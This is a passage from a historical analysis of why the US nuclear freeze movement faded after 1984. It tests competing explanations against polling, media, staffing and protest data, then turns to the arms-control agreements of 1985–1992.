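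Public opinion about nuclear war was also shifting in a way that should have helped the movement. In *Public Mood*, Yankelovich and Doble (1984) wrote that most Americans now thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. They concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms agreements and that the election was a chance to pursue them.

Support may have fallen after Gallup stopped asking about the freeze, but the polls of 1982 to 1984 give no sign of it.

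### Concern about war peaked after the election

Gallup regularly asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country and recorded up to three answers from each person. The percentages below come from *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics.

| Survey | War, nuclear war, international tensions | Other international problems | Unemployment |
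|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3 | 2 | 61 |
| April 1983 | 11 | 2 | 54 |
| October 1983 | 14 | 7 | 41 |
| February 1984 | 11 | 11 | 29 |
| January 1985 | 27 | Not listed | 20 |
| July 1986 | 22 | Not listed | 23 |
| April 1987 | 23 | Not listed | 13 |
| September 1988 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| May 1989 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In October 1982, the freeze movement was near its height. The Central Park rally had taken place four months earlier, and nine states would vote on the freeze in less than three weeks. Yet only 3 per cent of Americans named war as a top problem, while twenty times as many named unemployment.

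Public attention to the issue then rose while the movement declined. The jump from 11 to 27 per cent in Gallup's figures after February 1984 is probably exaggerated, because the separate line for other international problems disappears from the table at the same time. If Gallup merged the two categories, the comparable earlier figure could be as high as 22 per cent. Even so, the total was higher in January 1985 than before the election, and it didn't collapse until some time between April 1987 and September 1988.

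Another poll supports this. In early January 1985 a Connecticut firm, Public Policy Analysis, found that 26 per cent of 1,017 adults named nuclear war as the country's chief concern, up from 17 per cent in 1982. The share naming unemployment had fallen from 46 to 24 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985). John Phelan, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, presented the results and said that worrying about being vaporised depended on "whether your stomach is full or empty". The firm's 1982 figure is much higher than Gallup's, so the two series are not interchangeable, but both rose.

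The Gallup category is much broader than nuclear war. In January 1986 it reached 30 per cent, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that only 11 per cent named nuclear war and the arms race. Others were thinking of terrorism or the Middle East. The category could therefore rise without any increase in concern about nuclear war.

The American National Election Studies' *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies* has the most detailed figures for the election, based on interviews with 2,257 people. When interviewers asked about the country's most important problems, 16 per cent mentioned disarmament, 12 per cent nuclear war and 12 per cent preserving peace. Some people may have given more than one of these answers, so the share who mentioned at least one was between 16 and 40 per cent. Government spending came first with 36 per cent, followed by unemployment with 29.

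People could think a nuclear war quite likely and still not call it the most important problem. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* cites Gallup polls in which 52 per cent of Americans saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years at the end of 1983, and 29 per cent did in 1989. In a 1986 study, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick asked people why they had not named nuclear war as the most important problem. The most common answer, quoted in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), was that it was a worry for "the distant future", while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts mattered "here and now".

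### News coverage

The evidence on news coverage is the weakest of the four. Wittner describes a decline but gives no count of newspaper or television stories. Common Dreams likewise reports that press attention faded quickly, without giving figures. Historians therefore agree that coverage fell, but the size and exact timing of the drop are uncertain.

Some news outlets had given the freeze little attention before then, too. In The Harvard Crimson's *Nuking the Freeze* (1982), a sympathetic writer complained that a Boston television station had updated viewers on election night about every state ballot question except the freeze. The next morning CBS interviewed a freeze organiser for about two minutes near the end of its programme.

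Andrew Rojecki's Northwestern University dissertation, *Arms control movements and the media*, examines media coverage of the freeze from 1981 to 1984. He found that the amount of space journalists gave the movement varied with the administration's policy-making and editors' own policies. Television was more likely than the elite newspapers to highlight the core issues because its reports were simpler. If coverage followed official policy, it would probably have shrunk after Congress voted and the arms talks stopped, whatever the public thought.

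### Marches, staff and money

Most people who supported the freeze in polls did nothing else for it. Fiske found that the typical American did not write to politicians, join or give money to an antinuclear group, or sign a petition. The campaign therefore depended on a small minority, whose activity could fall without any change in the polls.

The Central Park rally, held for the United Nations special session on disarmament in 1982, drew at least 750,000 people. The New York march for the next special session, in 1988, drew only 60,000, according to the International Disarmament Institute. The two are comparable because they shared a city and an occasion, but they were six years apart, so the figures do not show when attendance fell.

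Local organising kept growing for longer than the marches might suggest. Wittner reports that more than 370 city councils and 71 county councils had endorsed the freeze by November 1983. Langille gives a total of nearly 500 for April 1984, and says that hundreds of the smaller local groups had formed within the past year. These endorsement totals are cumulative, so they could only rise, and the two writers may have counted differently. Still, the movement was apparently gaining ground in some places months after the Senate rejected the freeze.

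The steepest drop in staff came right after the 1984 election, when Freeze Voter went from 20 full-time employees to one, its new director, Chip Reynolds. Election groups normally shrink after an election, so this was not necessarily a collapse. A year later Freeze Voter had 41 affiliates, one more than at the election. In November 1985 supporters around Los Angeles scheduled 100 fundraising parties, which brought in an average of $500 each, double the planned minimum.

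By 1987 Reynolds himself acknowledged that the movement was losing momentum. Donations had fallen, local groups were spending much of their time on internal problems, and so many peace organisations were asking for money that the public was confused. Politicians had added to the appeals. *Hiroshima hustle* criticised political action committees connected with Edward Markey, the freeze's sponsor in the House, and described the valuable donor list he had built on the nuclear issue. The article called the practice legal but warned that such committees could hurt the causes they claimed to promote. Freeze Voter's educational arm came to depend mostly on foundation grants.

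The table compares the dates of the different declines.

| Indicator | Peak | Fall | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a freeze | About 72% in 1982 and 1983 | None by spring 1984 | Comparable polls after September 1984 |
| Salience of war and international tensions | 27% in January 1985, 30% in January 1986 | From 23% in April 1987 to 5% in September 1988 | A regular figure for nuclear war alone |
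| News coverage | 1982–83 | After 1983 | Number of stories each year |
| Marches in New York | 750,000 or more, June 1982 | 60,000 in 1988 | Comparable marches in between |
| Freeze Voter | 20 staff, 20,000 volunteers and nearly $3.5 million, 1984 | One full-time employee after the election, and less money by 1987 | Yearly income and number of volunteers |
| The national freeze campaign | Unknown | Unknown | Yearly budget, staff, membership and foundation grants |

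By these dates, news coverage fell first, then the paid election staff, and the share of people naming war as a top problem fell about three years after that. Americans were still worried about war when the movement lost its place in politics, so fading worry was not the cause. In January 1985, when Freeze Voter was down to one full-time employee, many more people named war and international tensions as a top problem than in the autumn of 1982, when the freeze was winning votes all over the country.

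### The merger with SANE

Freeze Voter and the national campaign began discussing a merger in 1985, because the public often saw them as rivals for the same money and volunteers. But the law allowed the national campaign to raise money only from its members, and the two groups decided that a merger would weaken the network and financial base that Freeze Voter had built.

The national campaign merged with SANE instead. SANE had opposed the nuclear arms race since 1957 and had helped to organise the Central Park rally. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection dates the merger to December 1987, but Nuclear Times (1987), the movement's magazine, was already using the name "SANE/Freeze" in its July–August issue. The two groups probably completed the legal process in December. They had also hoped to include Freeze Voter, but legal problems again prevented it.

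Freeze Voter continued on its own. In November 1985 it was supporting five Senate candidates. Tom Daschle of South Dakota and Alan Cranston of California won the following year, and the other three lost. In 1988 it worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists on a mailing to convention delegates from both parties, a much more modest project than trying to elect different politicians. By then, all of its staff had announced that they would leave after the election. The board dissolved the group on 1 February 1989 and gave the assets of its training and education arms to the Professionals' Coalition for Nuclear Arms Control, which closed in 1992.

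SANE/FREEZE renamed itself Peace Action in 1993. Thirty years after Forsberg's Call, Wittner wrote that Peace Action was still the largest grassroots peace and disarmament organisation in the United States.

Some local supporters also stayed active after national news coverage had declined. Suzy Marks and her husband Wally had become involved in 1979 and worked on the California ballot measure of 1982. One Sunday in November 1985, after what the Los Angeles Times called a hiatus, they invited their neighbours in Brentwood Glen to a buffet supper and a talk about arms control. Wally delivered 300 invitations by hand, and about 50 people came. One guest wanted to be sure that the Markses were not supporting candidates who favoured one-sided arms control, and Wally told him that they supported "bilateral and verifiable" arms control only.

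## Why the movement faded

Historians and former activists have blamed the decline of the freeze on each other, Congress, the press, Reagan, the Democrats and the public's short memory. Most of these explanations are plausible, and most people who offer one also offer another. The timing of events helps to narrow them down. According to Wittner, news coverage dropped rapidly after 1983, so Mondale's defeat in November 1984 cannot have started the drop.

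The same test works for the other explanations if each kind of decline is considered separately, because they happened at different times. Media coverage began to fall before paid election work collapsed at the end of 1984, and the share of Americans naming war as a top problem stayed high until 1987.

| Explanation | When the decline should begin | What should go first |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians weakened the demand and SDI replaced it | 1982 or 1983 | Activists' commitment, then public support |
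| The news media dismissed the movement and dropped it | When coverage fell | Coverage, then recruits and donations |
| The move to Washington left local groups idle | 1982 or 1983 | Local activity |
| Activists fell out over aims and tactics | Whenever the disputes got worse | The coalition |
| The movement lost the election | After 6 November 1984 | Staff, money and morale |
| The threat seemed to recede | Early 1984 | Fear of war |
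| The public tired of the problem | Once its difficulty sank in | Salience |

Wittner's date is only approximate. Kemper offers a little support for it in *More Than a FREEZE*, reporting that the word "freeze" peaked in 1983 in Google's collection of scanned English-language books. But that search also counts unrelated uses of the word, such as wage freezes, and books take time to write and print.

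### Politicians and "Star Wars"

Maar argues that the freeze "became the victim of its own successes". It grew quickly, took in very different kinds of people and moved from local campaigns to Washington. Politicians there used its popularity to win elections while weakening the freeze resolution. Reagan then took its momentum with SDI, the missile-defence programme that critics called "Star Wars". Maar quotes the freeze activist Pam Solo, who thought the administration was using SDI to co-opt "the movement's moral and political ground".

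Forsberg put more of the blame on the Democrats. In the 1990s Catherine Cevoli, a former freeze volunteer, interviewed several of the movement's leaders for an article on ZNetwork. Forsberg told her that their first mistake was believing that a non-binding resolution meant anything, and compared it to "a referendum supporting apple pie". She had wanted Congress to release money for new nuclear weapons only if the president proposed a freeze and the Soviet Union rejected it. Instead, the Democratic candidates of 1984 offered to stop different weapons, and Mondale, as she remembered it, offered to stop none but still said he supported the freeze. She thought this lip service helped Reagan, because he always seemed to believe what he said.

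Congress weakened the freeze resolution between March 1982 and May 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, and media coverage of the movement fell afterward. This order is consistent with both developments having contributed to the movement's decline. But Congress began weakening the resolution three months before the Central Park rally and eight months before most of the state votes, so this did the movement no visible harm at first.

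Disappointment with Congress seems to have led committed activists into electoral politics before it led any of them to quit. They were the people one would expect to be discouraged, since few others followed the amendments. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Defense Department official who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Cevoli that he was enormously disillusioned when members of Congress voted for the freeze and then for the MX, and others must have felt the same. But in the eighteen months after those votes, activists built Freeze Voter from nothing and recruited 20,000 volunteers.

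There is no sign that SDI reduced public support for the freeze, though one would expect it to have done so. Maar writes that popular support began to wane after September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but the polls do not show a decline, since support was still about 70 per cent the following spring. The shooting may instead have made supporters less willing to campaign for a deal with Moscow, even if they still told pollsters it was a good idea.

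In his chapter of *How Social Movements Matter*, the sociologist David Meyer traces the movement's weakness to its demand for a bilateral freeze, which won wide support but later helped the Reagan administration co-opt it. Reagan could agree that both countries should act together and propose his own talks, while his officials accused the Soviet Union of chemical warfare and of breaking treaties, which implied that no such agreement could work. A unilateral demand would have been harder to co-opt, but it would also have attracted far fewer people.

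### The news media

Entman and Rojecki's *Freezing out the public* (1993) used the freeze as a case study of how news media keep the public quiet, or even supportive, when a government opposes what a stable majority wants. In their account, journalists presented the movement as emotional and inexpert, then lost interest in it.

Andrew Rojecki's dissertation, *Arms control movements and the media*, compares coverage of the freeze with coverage of the 1957–1963 campaign against nuclear testing. During the earlier campaign, journalists hardly questioned the moral authority of those who wanted a say in arms control. By the 1980s they were more likely to defer to experts, even though the experts had partisan interests. Rojecki (1999), in *Silencing the Opposition*, links this to a gradual change in political culture, as government agencies, think tanks and university departments took over the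 debate. This was a particular problem for the freeze, which had grown by persuading people that they could judge the arms race without being experts.

Support held steady in 1982 and 1983, when coverage was heaviest, which suggests that dismissive coverage did not turn people against the movement. Such coverage better explains why so large a majority put so little pressure on the government, which is closer to the question Entman and Rojecki asked.

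The loss of media coverage fits the timing of the movement's decline better than its known losses of staff and money, which came later. A group that relies on casual volunteers needs publicity to reach them.

The dates cannot show whether press coverage fell while the movement was still strong or only after it had begun to shrink. If coverage followed official policy, as Rojecki found, it would have fallen once Congress had voted and the missile talks had stopped, however active the movement still was. But the marches may have shrunk first. In The Nation's *Remembering June 12*, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Central Park rally, Jonathan Schell called the rally the high-water mark and said that protest "thereafter receded steadily".

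Better data on protest would help, but researchers often take it from the news. Meyer's *Peace Protest and Policy*, for example, used mass media sources to identify the periods when antinuclear movements were active. This is a sensible way to cover several decades, but it almost guarantees that measured mobilisation will rise and fall with coverage, so it cannot show which changed first.

### The move to Washington

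Meyer (1993) argues in *Institutionalizing Dissent* that the American system of government is good at absorbing movements like the freeze. James Madison designed it to cope with dissent by dividing power among many institutions. Challengers can get into some of these fairly easily and have many places to take part, often in a ritual way. Meyer thinks this access breaks movements up, co-opts them and uses up their energy. He calls the three parts of this process marginalization, depoliticization and institutionalization.

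The freeze movement had plenty of political access, including hearings, floor debates, a plank in the Democratic platform and more than 150 convention delegates. This work required lobbyists and lawyers more than canvassers.

The California campaign of 1982 had already shown what this could do to local groups. According to Maar, Harold Willens made the decisions in Los Angeles and expected everyone else to follow them, which annoyed activists in the north of the state. Willens feared that a "silly fringe group" would capture the campaign. Although the campaign won its vote, one activist complained to the journalist Paul Loeb that it had spent its money on advertisements when it should have built networks "that can generate 100 letters at a moment's notice".

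The coalition was also looser than its list of endorsements suggested. Meyer writes in *How Social Movements Matter* that arms-control groups and members of Congress "flocked" to the freeze in 1982 because they had no other visible way to criticise Reagan, and that some of them did not share its aims. Kemper writes that the word "freeze" was broad enough for supporters to read their own meanings into it, including a general dislike of the politicians in Washington. Such supporters could leave without changing their minds once the build-down or the fight over the MX gave them another way to oppose the administration.

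Hundreds of new local groups formed in the year before April 1984, although older groups may have been losing members at the same time. If the move to Washington had drawn people away from the local groups, the decline should have begun earlier, in 1982 or 1983. Freeze Voter also gave local volunteers plenty to do for most of 1984. The claim that they had too little to do therefore fits 1985 and later much better than the period when media coverage fell.

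Some activists moved on to other causes. Randy Kehler, who had coordinated the national campaign, told Cevoli he had concluded that big money made the political process very hard to influence. He went to work on campaign finance reform, which he considered less of an uphill battle than the freeze, though not an easy one.

### Disagreements among activists

Many opponents of nuclear weapons never much liked the freeze. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* is a first-hand account by one of them, who was repeatedly jailed for days or weeks for protesting at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which had designed half of the American nuclear arsenal. His circle thought the freeze campaign was wary of direct action and keener to halt the arms race than to abolish the weapons. They also believed that the United States had a duty to dismantle its arsenal whatever other countries did, the unilateral position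 that Forsberg had asked peace groups to give up. Some freeze campaigners also grew impatient and eventually founded a separate group, American Peace Test, to practise civil disobedience at the Nevada Test Site.

William Sloane Coffin, a New York minister who later became president of SANE/Freeze, told Cevoli that the campaign had lacked a goal because "we weren't clear abolitionists". He also regretted that it had been so hard to connect nuclear weapons with the money spent on them. Willens had cut that connection from the California ballot measure because it would lose votes. Both men may have been right, since the demand that wins a referendum need not be the one that holds activists together for ten years.

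The sociologist Robert Benford studied arguments of this kind in a 1993 article, *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*. A "frame" here is an account of what is wrong and what people should do about it. Benford distinguished between arguments about the nature of the problem, about the remedy, and about how to present the case to the public. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer cites him for the observation that organisers and officials could use the same terms to mean very different things. Kennedy and Reagan, for example, both supported a "freeze".

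Disagreement among activists does not easily explain the decline, because they were already arguing about aims in 1979, at Georgetown in 1981 and before the Central Park rally, when the movement was growing fastest. Disagreement can explain the decline only if it got worse, which it may well have. Meyer points out that groups on the same side manage their rivalry more easily while a movement is growing, and compete harder when money is short. Forsberg likewise placed the "typical fragmenting of the peace movement" in Reagan's second term. That would make the quarrels partly a result of the decline, though they could still have sped it up.

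The movement changed its message too late to matter. In *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, Marullo used surveys of American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992 and found them moving away from bilateral ideas like the freeze, towards international cooperation and global interdependence. The movement had already shrunk by then, and the Soviet Union, the other party to the proposed freeze, dissolved in 1991.

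### The defeat of 1984

Maar writes in his book on the movement, as quoted by Cortright, that Reagan's re-election did "irreparable damage" to the freeze and left it "smoldering in the ashes" of Mondale's campaign. Cortright, who led SANE in those years, thinks this is overstated. He agrees that the freeze campaign lost some momentum after 1984, but says that membership of SANE and other groups kept rising and that their lobbying had some success. The two accounts are partly about different things, since the freeze campaign could decline while other peace groups took in its supporters.

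The timing test rules out the election as the start of the decline, with two reservations. Editors can lose interest in a cause they expect to fail, so the expectation of defeat might have reduced coverage before the election. Also, "after 1983" could describe a decline that was mostly over by the summer of 1984 or one that continued for years. If most of the decline came in 1985, the election would matter much more.

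The election is still the best explanation for what happened immediately afterwards. Freeze Voter had grown until polling day and then let almost all its staff go. Forsberg and Sommaripa's four-year plan had also run out, and voters had just re-elected the president the movement most wanted to replace. Maar quotes the British historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson, who thought that most social movements last about six years and achieve little if they have not made an impact by then. The freeze roughly fits this pattern, but the pattern does not explain why the movement faded.

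Ellsberg read the result differently. Polls had shown that at least three-quarters of the public agreed with the movement, yet Reagan still won in a landslide. Ellsberg told Cevoli this could only mean that the arms race was "a rather low priority in people's minds". On this reading, the election exposed a weakness the movement had from the beginning. Gallup's figures support him, since hardly anyone named war as a top problem in the autumn of 1982, when the movement looked unstoppable.

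### A less frightening president

Meyer argues in *How Social Movements Matter* that antinuclear movements grow when the arms race takes a threatening new turn and subside when people see less of a threat, often because of an arms-control agreement or a change of policy.

The earlier campaign against nuclear testing is the clearest precedent for the freeze movement's decline. In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that banned most tests but allowed them underground. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of the quiet years that followed, quotes the usually sceptical journalist I. F. Stone: "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again." Meyer notes in *How to Save the World* that the number of tests then rose, but they were out of sight. From 1965 the Vietnam War also gave peace activists a more urgent cause, according to the International Disarmament Institute, which draws on Robert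 Kleidman's history of the two campaigns. A movement can evidently fade after a concession that leaves most of the danger in place.

The freeze movement had won no treaty by 1984. The only success it could point to was Reagan's change of tone, which does not fit the timing of the movement's decline well. In April 1982 he first said that nobody could win a nuclear war, but the movement's largest rally and most of its state victories came afterwards. He began to soften his tone more consistently in January 1984, about when coverage was falling, but Americans did not become less worried then. More of them named war and international tensions as a top problem in January 1985 than a year earlier, even after allowing for Gallup's change of categories.

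In *How to Save the World*, Meyer gives a subtler version that is consistent with these figures. He thinks people stop mobilising once the government and Congress seem at least partly able to handle the danger. People might be as frightened as before but see less need to canvass because someone finally seemed to be dealing with the problem. This is plausible, and Cortright similarly believes that Reagan won partly by presenting himself as a peace candidate. But it is hard to test without regular polls on whether people trusted the government to prevent a war. The arms talks were suspended for the whole of 1984, so any such trust was based on what Reagan said he would do.

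Schell cites one series of CBS and *New York Times* polls in which support for higher military spending fell from 61 per cent in 1981 to 16 per cent in 1985. This suggests that the public had not simply come to support Reagan's original policy, though some of the fall may have come from people who had wanted an increase and were satisfied with the one they got.

### Fatigue

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his main example. People discover a problem, become alarmed, and are confident that they can solve it quickly. They then realise how much a solution would cost and how many habits and interests it would disturb, and their attention gradually moves on, although the problem remains.

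The freeze movement roughly fits this pattern. It began with a four-page proposal that anyone could understand, and by 1983 the House was debating the replacement of submarines. But a freeze would have cost most Americans nothing and might have saved them money, so what discouraged people was how hard it was to get one. Timing is again the bigger problem for this explanation. If the public had tired of the subject by 1984, fewer people should have named war as a top problem, but more did.

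The fatigue may have been narrower, a weariness with thinking about nuclear war. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, suggests that the public may have reached a "saturation point" at which it could no longer contend with the threat. Schell told Cevoli that the subject was "just too horrible to think about all the time". People who felt this way might well have named nuclear war when Gallup polled them but avoided meetings about it.

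Exhaustion among the volunteers is a more plausible explanation. They were too few to show up in a national poll, and many had been collecting signatures or canvassing for years. "It's not normal to go to meetings on weekends," Cortright told Cevoli, adding that they had done it because they were "scared out of [their] minds". Cevoli herself had read obsessively about nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, but ten years later she gave the arms race no thought.

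Meyer objects to Downs by name, arguing that explanations based on fatigue or inevitable cycles overlook how movements and political institutions affect each other. That seems right for the public as a whole, whose concern outlasted the movement. It is less convincing for the volunteers, who could have been both worn out and encouraged by Reagan's new tone.

### Causes that one case cannot separate

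Several of these explanations fit together. Once Congress had voted and Reagan had made his own proposals, reporters had less to cover. With less coverage, local groups would have found it harder to recruit and raise money, and they were putting what they had into an election. When they lost it, they had no plan for the following year, and rival organisations were competing for a shrinking pool of donors. Most writers on the decline accept some mixture of these causes. Forsberg listed progress in arms control, Gorbachev's reforms and the fragmenting of the movement during Reagan's second term, and said that "combination did us in".

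Other explanations are disputed. Polls suggest that the public did not grow less worried during 1984, so reduced fear probably does not explain the decline. It is unclear whether falling media coverage weakened the movement or resulted from its decline, which matters for assigning blame. Accounts also disagree about whether the movement declined because officials had met some of its demands or because they had only pretended to.

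The timing test does little to settle these last two questions, because too much happened at once. In the ten months from March 1983, Reagan announced SDI, the House passed its weakened resolution and backed the MX, the Soviet Union shot down the airliner, the Senate rejected the freeze, the first new missiles reached West Germany, the arms talks stopped and Reagan began to speak more gently. Any explanation that puts the cause in 1983 passes the test. Monthly counts of news stories, members and donations might separate some of these explanations, but even with good counts there would be only one movement to study and many events that could have affected it.

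Schell concluded that the reasons for the decline were "full of paradox and, in the last analysis, possibly unknowable". He was thinking mainly of how the movement and Reagan, its chief opponent, could both have succeeded. He had been more confident when Cevoli interviewed him, saying that things had changed "and that's why the Freeze died away". His later doubt is reasonable if it concerns how much each cause contributed. But something can be known about the causes, because the evidence counts against a late one, such as the election, and against any loss of public support before the election.

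Other countries offer a partial comparison with the American case. According to Meyer, peace movements in most Western countries had subsided by the mid-1980s. Mondale and the House of Representatives cannot explain the decline abroad. This favours causes that crossed borders, such as relations between the superpowers. But the European movements had suffered their own defeat when NATO's missiles arrived, so they may have faded at the same time for a different reason.

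In New Zealand the movement kept growing. By early 1984 more than 65 per cent of the population lived in places that had declared themselves nuclear-free. The Labour Party took up the cause, won that year's election and banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Public support for a ban rose from about 50 per cent in 1982 to 76 per cent in March 1985, while the freeze was dropping out of American politics. New Zealand was far from any likely battlefield, and its government could grant what the activists wanted on its own, whereas an American president needed Moscow's agreement for a bilateral freeze.

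## What the freeze changed in arms control, 1985–1992

The first agreements of the kind the freeze movement had wanted came after most Americans had stopped hearing about the movement. Between 1985 and 1992 the superpowers resumed negotiations, scrapped a class of missiles, agreed to cut their long-range arsenals and stopped testing nuclear weapons. Wittner concludes that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. Reagan's admirers credit him, while others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985.

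### The agreements and the Call

In January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko agreed to resume the arms talks, which reopened in Geneva two months later. Gorbachev's first initiative was to stop Soviet underground nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He meant the halt to last until the end of the year but extended it through 1986, although Reagan did not join it.

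In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages. That October he and Reagan met in Reykjavik, where they considered enormous cuts and even abolition. Gorbachev wanted Reagan to confine SDI to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement. Von Hippel (2026) writes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that the meeting still energised the negotiations.

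On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) counts 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, together only 3 or 4 per cent of the existing arsenals. START I, signed on 31 July 1991, cut long-range weapons. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

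| Step | What it met in the Call | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Talks resume, March 1985 | None of the three bans | Any agreement |
| Soviet test moratorium, August 1985 to the end of 1986 | A halt to testing by one side | American tests, and all production and deployment |
| Reykjavik, October 1986 | None of the three bans, though the leaders discussed going much further | Any agreement |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | An end to testing, producing and deploying one class of missile, with inspections | Warheads, missiles on ships and aircraft, and all long-range weapons |
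| START I, July 1991 | The reductions that the Call wanted after a freeze | Bans on testing and making warheads, and on new types of missile |
| US testing law, October 1992 | An end to American tests, two years after the last Soviet one | Production and deployment |

The INF Treaty applied to medium-range missiles the freeze that Forsberg had proposed for all nuclear weapons, and also required their destruction. It confirmed her warning that under a partial agreement, work would shift to whatever remained legal. Each side could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. Gassert and colleagues note that in autumn 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that the Pershing II's warhead was about to return to Europe inside a new bomb.

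Wittner also writes that by the early 1990s the two countries had ceased testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. He is right about testing but overstates the rest. The United States put 50 MX missiles into silos and began deploying Trident II missiles on submarines in 1990. It did stop making plutonium for weapons, as a freeze would have required, but it closed the reactors over safety concerns after the Chernobyl accident. The superpowers reduced their arsenals without ever freezing them, which is closer to what Reagan had asked for in 1982 than to what Forsberg had asked for.

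### Getting Reagan to negotiate

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf joined the freeze protests as a student, worked against the MX as an intern, and then wrote a doctoral dissertation to find out whether any of it had made a difference. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) summarises his finding that protesters can influence a government by mobilising public opinion, forming coalitions with members of Congress, backing officials who already agree with them, and making contacts in the other country. Sometimes officials also find the protesters' analysis or moral argument persuasive.

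Knopf thinks protesters have most influence before negotiations begin, because they can help decide what governments talk about. In the 1950s, protests at home and abroad against radioactive fallout pushed the Eisenhower administration towards a specific measure, an end to nuclear tests, although Eisenhower had preferred ideas of his own. The freeze movement had a more general effect. It never got its proposal adopted, but it made Reagan begin talks with the Soviets earlier than he had intended and hurried his officials into preparing proposals. Knopf finds that protesters have little influence over the details once serious bargaining starts, though they can matter again when a treaty needs votes in the Senate.

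Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tested part of this account statistically and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. The test covers only the American government's decisions to negotiate, so it cannot show that protest led to better treaties. But its result agrees with the White House memos of 1982, which makes the effect on Reagan's decision to open talks one of the better-supported claims about the freeze. The evidence that the movement changed Reagan's rhetoric is about as good, since his staff timed his new language for Ground Zero Week.

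The case that the freeze movement pushed Reagan to negotiate is weaker for 1985 and after. He had won his last election and Freeze Voter had one employee left, so he had less to fear from the movement, yet he negotiated more seriously than before. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, answers that activists had shifted their effort to Congress, and that membership of SANE and similar groups peaked around 1986. In 1986 the House voted to curtail nuclear testing, limit tests of anti-satellite weapons and cut the money requested for SDI. These votes show that the lobby was still strong in the House. They explain Reagan's diplomacy less convincingly, because several of the measures never became law and he could have waited them out.

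### What Gorbachev took from the movements

Wittner calls Gorbachev a "movement convert". Gorbachev often met Western disarmament campaigners, including freeze leaders. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, activists handed him petitions for a joint halt to testing. The petitions had more than a million signatures, which Cortright says the activists had gathered in three months. In a May 1988 interview with the Washington Post, Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of the public, scientists, doctors, ecologists and antiwar organisations.

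This is a direct acknowledgement, but he made it to an American newspaper in the month of Reagan's visit to Moscow, when he had good reason to be gracious. The statement also does not show that he would have acted differently without the movements.

The scientists' contacts are easier to trace. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes them. After Reagan announced SDI, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov organised a committee of scientists, which wrote to American colleagues asking whether they still opposed missile defence. Frank von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists and had co-written an article on the freeze, was one of two who replied that they did. The two groups began visiting each other. Von Hippel (2013) recalled that the Americans did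 not know at the time that Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust".

Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy on the committee, led studies that advised the Soviet government against building its own SDI, on the grounds that developing ways to defeat the American system would be much cheaper.

The scientists' most practical achievement was to address the old objection that a test ban would be hard to verify. American opponents argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavern, reducing its seismic signal by a factor of 300. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation run seismic stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with instruments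 that could pick up higher frequencies than usual, which helped them distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

A month later the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic impact on the House. They took part in these events and so are not neutral, but the timing of the vote supports their claim. It was also harder to argue that Moscow would never allow inspection when Americans had seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

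In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista similarly concludes that such contacts sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The mass movement deserves only some of the credit for them, because Velikhov and Sagdeev had also been talking through the US National Academy of Sciences to senior American physicists, some of whom had advised the US government on nuclear weapons.

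### Reagan's wishes and Moscow's interests

Several writers think Reagan would have sought deep reductions even without protests. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* makes this case, as does *Reagan's Secret War* by Martin and Annelise Anderson, who both worked for Reagan. In her chapter of the volume by Gassert and colleagues, the historian Beth Fischer draws on the Andersons and writes that Reagan called for eliminating nuclear weapons about 150 times as president. She once argued that he reversed his policy in 1983–84, but now sees his military build-up, SDI and the INF Treaty as parts of one plan to get rid of the weapons.

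The best evidence for this view comes from early 1981, before the freeze was a national force, when few people outside New England had voted on one. At his first press conference as president, in January, Reagan said he wanted to negotiate an actual reduction in nuclear arms. That spring he drafted a letter to Brezhnev about a world without nuclear weapons, which astonished Alexander Haig.

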